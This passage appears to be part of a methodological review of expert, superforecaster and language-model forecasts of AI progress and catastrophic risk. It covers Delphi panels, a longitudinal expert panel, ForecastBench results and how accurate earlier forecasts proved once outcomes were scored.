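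Agreement about responsibility also differs from agreement about danger. Evidence could settle which groups AI is likely to harm, but whether a company that rents out computing power should answer for its customers' AI systems depends largely on values. Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve the disagreements that remained after their Delphi. The 2023 project gives little reason to expect this for catastrophic risks, since it identified useful cruxes but the two camps hardly changed their views.

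### Who answered, and for which risks

The recruitment method probably raised the panel's estimates. The organisers invited 826 people from their own database or on colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or answered appeals on professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a long survey about AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do. The size of the effect is unknown because there are no answers from those who declined.

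Letting experts choose which risks to rate keeps them from guessing about subjects they don't know, but it adds a second source of selection. Someone may specialise in a danger because she thinks it is serious. Self-selection also means that a different group rated each risk. Only 34 people claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 84 for weapons and cyberattacks and 163 for AI's lack of transparency. Environmental harm and weapons both scored 12% with mitigations, but if environmental specialists are generally more pessimistic than weapons specialists, the ranking will be wrong even if everyone answered honestly.

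In one question put to all the experts, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks among the three risks that concerned them most, and 23.5% included power centralisation. Both risks also ranked near the top for severity. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern but only 20th for severity. This may be because outsiders and specialists see overreliance differently, or because "concern" covers things the severity scale missed.

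The organisers chose panellists for subject knowledge over forecasting skill because they thought generalists couldn't distinguish 24 technical risks. That choice is sensible for describing how each risk might unfold but less suitable for estimating probabilities, and the panellists had no known record of accurate forecasts. As a rough check, Saeri and colleagues note that the estimates are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms. This is a loose standard, since it would count 3% and 20% as agreeing.

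The forecasts can't be checked against outcomes before the end of the decade, and scoring them may be difficult even then. If governments adopt new safeguards, as some surely will, the business-as-usual scenario won't have happened and its estimates can't be scored. The mitigation scenario is so loosely worded that experts may have imagined different policies. Someone will also have to judge whether events such as a "global breakdown of truth and trust" have occurred. Deaths and financial losses will be easier to count, but the experts gave one probability for all ten kinds of harm.

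### A policy Delphi on European AI governance

In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues used a policy Delphi to ask how the European Union should govern AI. In spring 2024 they invited 203 specialists from universities, think tanks, EU institutions and industry. Twenty-two people answered the first questionnaire, 19 answered the second, and 12 answered both.

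Most of the panel (86%) considered strong global institutions for governing AI by the end of the decade desirable, but only 28% thought them likely. About 81% expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up, and 86% called that outcome undesirable. When asked what would keep European rules useful as the technology changes, 84% rated money and staff for enforcement as important, compared with 61% for a definition of AI that doesn't depend on particular technologies.

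Respondents gave similar scores for the overall risk from AI, but their written comments showed that some were thinking of near-term harm to society and others of threats to human survival. In a survey that collected only scores, they would have appeared to agree.

The study can't show whether the panel learned from its own answers, because the second round asked new questions, included seven new people, and gave only a general account of the first round's findings. Ojanen and colleagues defend these choices by saying they wanted a wide range of views rather than convergence. That fits the aims of a policy Delphi, but the result is closer to two linked surveys than to a deliberation. They also suggest that a policy Delphi suits AI better than one that seeks consensus, but they had no consensus Delphi to compare it with. Only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from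 industry, which may help explain why 80% of the second panel opposed relying on self-regulation.

In 2024, 46% of the panel thought governments were unlikely to restrict large AI models severely on safety grounds within a few years, and 41% were neutral. Ojanen and colleagues observe that no such restrictions have followed so far. But "unlikely" on a five-point scale isn't a probability, so neither the Brier nor the logarithmic score applies.

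### Small panels and panels of language models

Some researchers add a live discussion between the rounds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one version, called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Experts study the background material and answer alone, then a facilitator leads a discussion with particular attention to their largest disagreements, and they answer again. They don't have to agree or change their answers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes how nine cybersecurity experts used this procedure to estimate the inputs for a risk model. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Because the experts answer both before and after the discussion, researchers can measure its effect.

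In a small panel, individual mistakes are easier to find but distort the results more. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes an exercise in which only seven experts gave estimates for every task. The organisers learned from conversations afterwards that two experts had misunderstood the question, and discarded their answers. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in increasing order of difficulty. More rounds wouldn't remove this bias if everyone saw the tasks in the same order.

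A human panel study with many questions can take weeks or months of skilled people's time. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) replaces the panel with language models. Each simulated expert receives a persona and gives an estimate with reasons. Another model acts as mediator and summarises the numbers and main arguments, and the simulated experts then revise their estimates. If all the personas run on one model, they probably share many of its errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separate people. But researchers can rerun such a panel with different evidence or a reworded question. They could also run it without feedback between rounds, which would give them the comparison group that the 272-expert study lacked, though only for language models.

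## Repeated polling without debate

The 2022 tournament, the 2023 project and the Delphi studies all lacked a comparison group. The closest substitute is a panel of experts who forecast at intervals without debating, since their answers show how much opinion changes on its own.

### A monthly panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute has run such a panel since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its design and first three surveys, or waves. The participants in those waves were 339 experts (119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

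A wave comes about once a month and has five or six questions, each with background data and rules for settling the answer. Panelists answer individually and write down their reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a wave, or about nine hours a year, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. By comparison, the median sceptic in the 2023 project worked 80 hours. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters $1,000. The institute also awards prizes for accuracy, measured with proper scoring rules, and for the best explanations.

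The panel is subject to social influence because the institute publishes results and panelists can compare their forecasts with everyone else's. In this respect the panel resembles a very slow Delphi study, except that nobody asks panelists to reconsider their answers after seeing the group's.

The organisers mostly invited people from lists of highly cited researchers, staff at AI companies and policy institutes, and similar groups. But 28% of the experts who answered the first wave had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, and only 8% worked at leading AI labs, compared with 18% of those invited. When Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to underrepresented groups, the main results hardly changed. That is reassuring, but weighting corrects only for the traits it uses, so some bias would remain if economists who worry about AI answered more often than equally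 senior economists who don't.

### What changed in nine months

In summer 2025 the panel forecast how much AI would matter to human society by 2040, and it answered the same question in Wave 8, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The question used a scale by the writer Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Each panelist divided 100% probability among the levels, and the expected level is the average of the levels weighted by those probabilities. A panelist who put 50% on level 7 and 50% on level 8 would have an expected level of 7.5.

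The table shows averages from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The averages for experts and superforecasters are based on the 264 people who answered both times.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

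A rise of 0.39 levels is equivalent to every superforecaster moving 39 percentage points of probability up by one level. The level that superforecasters most often chose as most likely rose from 7 in 2025 to 8 in 2026. The gap between them and the experts shrank by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17 levels, without a debate.

Superforecasters also no longer expect advanced AI to arrive later than experts do. Both groups gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in their jobs, at no more than five times the cost of their labour. If it arrives by then, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had expected a broadly similar system in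 2060 and experts in 2046, but that tournament used a different definition and mostly different experts. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than experts did.

### Events or something else

Events are a plausible cause of the change in the panel's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI improved faster between the two waves than many panelists had expected, and that soon after the panel made its forecasts, one model reached the score on a hard programming benchmark that the median expert had predicted for 2030. Earlier groups of superforecasters had hardly changed their forecasts after four months of argument in 2022 and eight weeks in 2023. This contrast suggests, but does not establish, that events persuade people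 better than arguments do.

However, Wave 8 measured the size of AI's impact, whether good or bad, while the debates measured the probability of catastrophe. In the same wave, about 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. A superforecaster could therefore move from level 7 to level 8 without becoming more worried. Wave 8 was the first to repeat an earlier question, but that question wasn't about catastrophe, so the comparison doesn't show that events changed anyone's estimate of the danger.

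Some of the movement is noise. Of the 264 people, 15% raised their expected level by more than one and 11% lowered it by more than one, and a few of these may have used the scale differently the second time. But noise is unlikely to explain the whole shift. If the changes follow a bell curve, with 26% of people moving by more than one level, their standard deviation is about 0.9. The average change for 50 superforecasters would then have a standard error of about 0.13, a third of the rise they reported.

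Taking part may itself have changed people's views. By Wave 8, regular panelists had spent nine months reading background data and writing forecasts about AI, which probably taught generalists more than it taught AI researchers. The institute had also published the results of the early waves, so superforecasters knew that experts expected faster progress. Superforecasters' move towards the experts could be partly due to some of them deferring.

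The public's answers complicate all of these explanations, because their average hardly rose even though they lived through the same months and were given the same surveys. Perhaps events change forecasts mainly among people who follow them closely. The institute could separate the effect of events from the effect of membership by asking newly recruited experts and superforecasters the same question. If their answers matched those of existing members, membership would explain little.

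### Forecasts of serious harm

Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered disasters of very different sizes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines the smaller kind as an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

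The table gives the median expert's probability that AI will cause the larger kind of catastrophe, in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The row without a scenario comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Assumption about AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
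| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Critics dispute how the panel's first wave measured the chance of each scenario.

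Experts thought the smaller event was about 30 times as likely as the catastrophe by 2050. Their written reasons help explain the difference. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but some expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Superforecasters gave the smaller event a higher probability than experts did, so their low estimates of extinction risk in earlier studies don't reflect a general belief that AI is harmless.

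The panel's 5% for 2100 is also well below the 12% that AI experts gave for a catastrophe on the same scale in the 2022 tournament. Recruitment could account for the whole difference, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The tournament had few AI specialists, and many of its experts had ties to effective altruism. The panel is much broader and includes economists, and people with ties to effective altruism make up about 12% of its weighted sample.

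The table also does not show that rapid progress would cause a fivefold rise in risk, because a conditional forecast can pick up other causes (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). For example, AI might progress rapidly because rival governments are racing, and the rivalry might also make war more likely. Risk would then be higher in the rapid scenario even if AI itself had added nothing. Asking people to compare scenarios shows which dangers they associate with fast progress, but only partly shows which ones they think slower progress would prevent.

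### Looking for cruxes by survey

Conditional questions can also reveal why people disagree, which was one of the main aims of the 2023 project. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with ten superforecasters and eight people experienced in AI research or in forecasting AI progress. Participants in this pilot survey gave probabilities and written reasons, and METR describes no stage in which they discussed their answers.

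The main question was whether AI progress would become at least three times as fast. The researchers measured progress by effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute grew by as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

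Without any assumption, the median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When participants assumed that tests had shown AI outperforming human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so most of the gap disappeared. Assuming that AI beat people at day-long research tasks made little difference, because many participants already expected that by 2027.

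The survey therefore found a good crux for the speed of AI progress, but the disagreement about its consequences was much larger. The researchers asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving in a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The median superforecaster put each below 0.5%, while the median expert put each above 18%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, so they remained far apart. Experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AI could do most human work. Superforecasters were divided on that, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent extreme results.

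There were only eight experts, so replacing one or two of them could change a median substantially. They were also an unusual group, since all had some experience of forecasting AI trends and only one had a doctorate in computer science. METR calls the results suggestive. Some participants also seem to have understood the definition of acceleration differently.

A larger survey found a similar pattern in economic forecasts. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were, and how each would affect the economy. Having both sets of answers lets researchers separate disagreement about the pace of AI progress from disagreement about its effects. If two economists agree that rapid progress would add one percentage point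 to growth, but one thinks rapid progress is 20% likely and the other 40%, their growth forecasts differ by 0.2 points. If they instead agree that rapid progress is 30% likely, but one expects it to add nothing to growth and the other expects four points, their forecasts differ by 1.2 points.

The surveyed experts' disagreement about long-run economic outcomes came mostly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would come. The tournament and the 2023 project had produced much the same finding about disagreement over catastrophe, after months of reading and argument. Surveys with well-chosen conditions may locate a disagreement with less effort, although participants can't question each other's reasons.

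### Language models against skilled forecasters

Software can answer the same questions every week cheaply, so its accuracy matters for any plan to replace or supplement human panels. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced parity on ForecastBench in July 2026, the leading system came from the company Cassi AI. The system splits each question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

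The test comparing Cassi's system with the superforecasters gave a one-sided p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the superforecasters' favour about 41% of the time. This is consistent with parity but doesn't prove it, because a test with too few questions can miss a real difference.

ForecastBench uses dataset questions, which software generates from series such as share prices, and market questions, which the organisers take from forecasting platforms. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, and Cassi's system then ranked above them on market questions. Good Judgment objects that the human forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are central to their method. It also notes that forecasts by an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of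 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. Copying the price can produce an accurate forecast, but it relies on traders' judgement, so it is weak evidence that the system could forecast an event for which no market exists.

A separate contest avoids the problem of an old human baseline by regularly setting a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs it. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance (p = 0.935). They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individual professionals still took the top four places in summer 2026.

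*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in a different Metaculus competition that summer. De Neufville works with a company that makes such systems, but a year earlier he had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. Together, these results are strong evidence that the best AI systems now forecast short-run questions about as well as skilled people.

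### An automated forecast of catastrophe

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing language models' forecasts of disasters. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a weekly process in which each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds, and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The headline figure is the median of four models' forecasts. The first four models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

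The four models' median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 figure was three times the human experts' 2%. Opus 5 gave the lowest forecast for that year, 1.5%, and GPT-6 Astra the highest, 7.5%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two models must each have given between 4.5% and 7.5%. Opus 5 was therefore well below the other three, which were fairly close together.

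The headline figure can change just because the set of models changes. The Forecasting Research Institute chooses one model from each family by its score on an index of AI capabilities, so new models replace old ones as the technology improves. If the middle two forecasts were both 6% and a new model forecasting 7% replaced Opus 5, the median would rise to 6.5% without any change in the world or in any model's forecast. Tracking each model separately would avoid this confusion.

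### Short-run skill and long-run forecasts

The institute cites the models' success on ForecastBench as a reason to take these forecasts seriously. That success is good reason to trust their arithmetic and their ability to gather evidence, but it is weak evidence that 6% is right. About 92% of the risk the models forecast before 2050 (5.53 of the 6 percentage points) falls after 2030, so even a perfect record on questions that resolve this decade would leave most of that forecast untested.

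Short-run and long-run questions also require different skills. Forecasters can often answer short-run questions using past frequencies, recent data or a market price, none of which exists for an AI catastrophe in the 2040s. Nobody has shown that short-run accuracy carries over to long-run risk, either for the models or for the people in the 2022 tournament.

Conditional questions are another weak point for models. Alexander reports that models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Specialists he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the models were still behind top superforecasters. This weakness is relevant to the automated outlook, which includes a conditional question about how the risk would change if AI capabilities advanced faster than the models predicted. On that assumption,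 their estimates of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

The institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to test forecasts of cause and effect. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to see how often each outcome follows. Nobody can replay the real world this way. Success in the game might not carry over to the real world, but the experiment should at least show whether models confuse causes with coincidences.

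Skilled forecasters also have a poor record on AI. Alexander writes that the best humans and the best AI systems have both underestimated progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one within months. If models underestimate progress, their estimates of risk may be too low, but the estimates may also be too high if the models overestimate the harm powerful AI would do.

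### Whether the models' errors are independent

Combining forecasts removes less error when the forecasters share their mistakes, and a formula shows how much less. Suppose n forecasts have errors of the same variance, σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The variance of the error in their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With four uncorrelated forecasts, the variance of the average is a quarter of σ². With a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.85σ², so three extra forecasters reduce the variance by only 15%. No number of additional forecasters would bring it below 0.8σ². The formula is for an average, but shared errors limit a median in the same way.

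The true correlation for catastrophe forecasts is unknown because measuring it would require outcomes. It is probably high, since all four models come from two companies, were trained on overlapping text, and can find the same articles online. Those articles include earlier forecasts by experts and superforecasters, so part of the models' agreement with one another, or with people, may come from reading the same numbers.

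Forecasts can differ widely and still share an error. Fable 5.1 gave at least three times the probability that Opus 5 gave, even though Anthropic made both. But if the true probability of a catastrophe by 2050 were 0.1%, all four models' forecasts would be too high by a factor of at least 15.

Metaculus's results also show that adding forecasters doesn't always help. Wilson found that a team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by about 12 points per question, while the ten best systems almost matched them. Metaculus could identify the best ten because its questions had resolved. For catastrophes by 2050, we have no comparable way to tell whether Opus 5 is an outlier that a median should discount or the only one of the four that is close to the truth.

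## How the AI forecasts that can be checked turned out

Nobody can yet score a forecast of catastrophe by 2050, but many forecasts of AI progress can now be checked against benchmark scores, competition results, company revenues and scientific milestones. The results show whether forecasters understood how fast AI was improving, which is only part of understanding how dangerous it might become.

### The 2022 tournament's resolved questions

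In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published scores for the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

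On AI, both groups expected too little, and superforecasters expected less than experts. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
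| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

(MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions up to postgraduate level, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text.)

Each benchmark figure here is most naturally read as the chance the forecaster gave to a score at least as high as the one AI reached. A calibrated forecaster's figures would average about 50% over many questions, since results would fall above and below her median equally often. It is safer to count the four results as one big surprise than as four, because the rapid improvement of language models lay behind all of them. If the questions had been independent, all four results would land in the most optimistic fifth of a calibrated forecaster's range only about once in 600 tries.

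Under the two standard scoring rules, the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad result gets a Brier score of 0.95 and a logarithmic score of −3.77. The experts' 8.6% gets 0.84 and −2.45. Both groups did much worse than someone who knew nothing and said 50%, who would have scored 0.25 and −0.69. The groups' Brier scores are close, but their logarithmic scores differ by 1.32, the natural logarithm of about 3.7, because the experts had thought the result about 3.7 times as likely.

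Experts did worse than superforecasters on some climate technology questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts expected more from the technology than superforecasters did, both on these questions and on AI. That optimism made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology, so their better AI forecasts are not clear evidence of special insight.

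### Medians and simple rules

The institute also compared participants' forecasts with those of two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either algorithm.

This result looks worse for the forecasters than it is, because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and "no change" is hard to beat on such questions. A forecaster who gives ten rare events a 3% chance each, and sees none of them happen, gets a slightly worse Brier score than an algorithm that assigns 0% every time. But if one of the events did happen, the algorithm's logarithmic score would be minus infinity. "No change" would also have been a very inaccurate forecast for the AI benchmarks, where scores were climbing fast.

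Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 84th. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that these medians were more accurate than predicting no change, and no evidence that they were more accurate than extrapolating trends. The most reliable gain in the study therefore came from taking the median, which anyone can do with forecasts collected by e-mail, without a tournament.

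### Did four months of discussion make the forecasts more accurate?

The institute's summary of the study compares groups, medians and algorithms, but not forecasts made before and after discussion. Karger had earlier acknowledged that too few people gave both an early and a late forecast on the short-run questions to show how forecasts changed. The published results therefore don't measure how deliberation affected accuracy.

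Two questions provide limited evidence, and they point in opposite directions. The first asked for the best score on the MATH benchmark by 2024. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that in the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters saw only a 5% chance of a score above 55%. AI had passed that level by June 2023, when the record was 69.6%. The superforecasters had raised their forecasts a great deal by the final stage, which was an improvement.

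But the median first-stage forecast dates from about July 2022, when the model Minerva raised the record from 7% to 50%. Anyone who read the news would have raised their forecast even without discussion. Discussion may still have helped spread the news and its lesson, since one participant cited Steinhardt's earlier results to warn teammates not to underestimate progress again. AI experts' forecasts were higher from the start, perhaps because they had heard about Minerva before making them.

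The second question, quoted in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, asked how much the computing power for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The tournament's full report shows that experts initially gave much higher forecasts than superforecasters, then lowered them after discussion, while superforecasters raised theirs a little. People who argued for low figures said that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for years and that faster growth couldn't last. According to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, both groups' forecasts implied much slower growth in spending than the historical trend. Spending has since risen steeply, so the experts' forecasts on this question probably became less accurate after discussion.

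### Why short-run accuracy says so little about catastrophe

The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. Short-run and long-run forecasting skill may be unrelated, but a small set of questions would also hide a modest link. Suppose the true correlation between skill and low risk estimates is 0.2, and lasting skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in people's scores on these questions, with luck accounting for the rest. The expected correlation between scores and risk estimates is then 0.2 × √0.25, or 0.1. With 169 people, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.08 in either direction, so the study would probably not have found a statistically significant link.

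Even a stronger correlation would not have settled who was right about extinction, because a person can correctly judge that AI is improving fast and still be wrong about what it will do to people.

It would be better to score forecasts of rare events directly, but this takes far more questions than anyone has. At the end of the tournament the median AI expert put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Imagine many independent questions on which two forecasters disagree by exactly this much, and suppose that 3% is right. On each question, the forecaster who says 3% expects to beat the other's logarithmic score by

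0.03 × ln(0.03/0.0038) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.9962) = 0.062 − 0.026 = 0.036

A forecaster's lead is measured in nats, the unit of information based on the natural logarithm. The odds reach 20 to 1 in favour of the better forecaster when her total lead is ln 20, or about 3 nats, which takes about 83 questions on average. If 0.38% is right instead, the expected gain is only 0.019 nats per question, and reaching the same odds takes about 160 questions.

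An average also doesn't show how much the result depends on luck. Each event that happens multiplies the odds in favour of the 3% forecaster by 7.9, and each one that doesn't happen multiplies them by 0.974. The table shows possible results for 83 questions if 3% is right.

| Events that happen | Chance of this | Odds after scoring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 9 to 1 for the wrong forecaster |
| One | 20% | About even |
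| Two | 26% | 7 to 1 for the right forecaster |
| Three or more | 46% | At least 58 to 1 for the right forecaster |

So even with more than twice as many questions as the tournament had resolved, there would be a 28% chance of learning nothing or being misled. That chance would be higher with real questions, partly because AI-related events tend to happen together or not at all. The participants most and least worried about AI also hardly differed in their short-run forecasts, so those forecasts reveal little about which group is better at forecasting.

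Experts and superforecasters disagree more clearly on some of the questions due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, so the answer depends on one man's judgement. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

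### Earlier contests on benchmarks

The first well-known forecasting miss on AI came from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned in 2021. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best scores on four benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. For June 2022, they predicted 12.7% on MATH, and the result was 50.3%. The results on both MATH and MMLU were in the far upper tail of the forecasters' distributions.

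The platform may be partly to blame. One participant recalled that its first version limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, so some people couldn't express as much uncertainty as they felt. He also thought that displaying current scores lowered uninformed people's forecasts.

After that result, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. He did fairly well, slightly overestimating progress on MATH, where the result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and underestimating it on MMLU, where the result fell at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but missed badly on MMLU again, although they had a month's more information. Steinhardt had pointed out in 2022 that their median forecast for MMLU, 72.5%, was lower than the 74.2% he thought was possible just by combining two existing methods.

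Steinhardt ranked the tournament's AI experts above its superforecasters, although he had to use Metaculus's later forecasts in place of results that weren't in yet. This reversed his impression from the year before. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI risks, still repeats the older view that experts underpredicted progress even more than other forecasters did. Steinhardt attributes the change partly to effort. In the first year he had judged experts by hallway conversations, while in the second they wrote down numbers and had a little money at stake. He also suggests that experts who volunteer forecasts are the ones most likely to be right. The evidence fits both explanations. Some experts also had private information. One entrant in both contests declined to forecast MMLU because he had known GPT-4's score months before the public.

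### A survey for 2025

Forecasters did better a few years later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people's answers to a survey that AI Digest ran around the start of 2025. The respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected rapid change. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as extinction.

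| Measure | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
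| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but based this on an earlier result of 66.3%. Against the corrected result, the forecast was off by more than 12 points. Some respondents had argued that companies would hesitate to report high Cybench scores, because these would suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks. Others had ignored the trend and relied on a feeling that the test was hard.

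The companies' revenue was almost twice the median forecast, partly because the survey used an outdated starting figure, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. But many respondents also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to triple at most, and it grew almost fivefold from the true end-of-2024 total of about $6.4 billion. Tripling would have brought it to only $19 billion.

Survey respondents also gave the probability that OpenAI would raise the risk grades it gives its models in several areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three grades rose, giving an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge the forecasters. Because OpenAI sets the grades itself, respondents were forecasting the company's decisions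 as well as its models' abilities. OpenAI dropped a fourth area, persuasion, from its framework in April 2025, so that question has no answer.

Respondents were furthest off on biology. Many argued, correctly in Epoch AI's view, that models would struggle to invent truly new threats. But a grade could also rise because a model gave useful help to people with only basic training, which respondents underestimated.

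Superforecasters and biology experts made a similar mistake in another 2025 study, which Epoch AI cites. They expected AI to take years to match expert virologists at solving laboratory problems, but a model already had. This was an error about the present, so testing the models could have corrected it without any forecasting skill. It matters for risk estimates because people often estimate the danger assuming that AI has a certain ability. If they think that ability is far off when it already exists, their overall estimate will be too low even if their conditional estimate is sound.

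Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the year ahead about as well as those who expected them later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference wasn't significant.

### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous unsolved problems, which are much harder than a benchmark. In August and September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked forecasters how likely AI was to solve one of them or substantially assist in solving one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave much the same answers.

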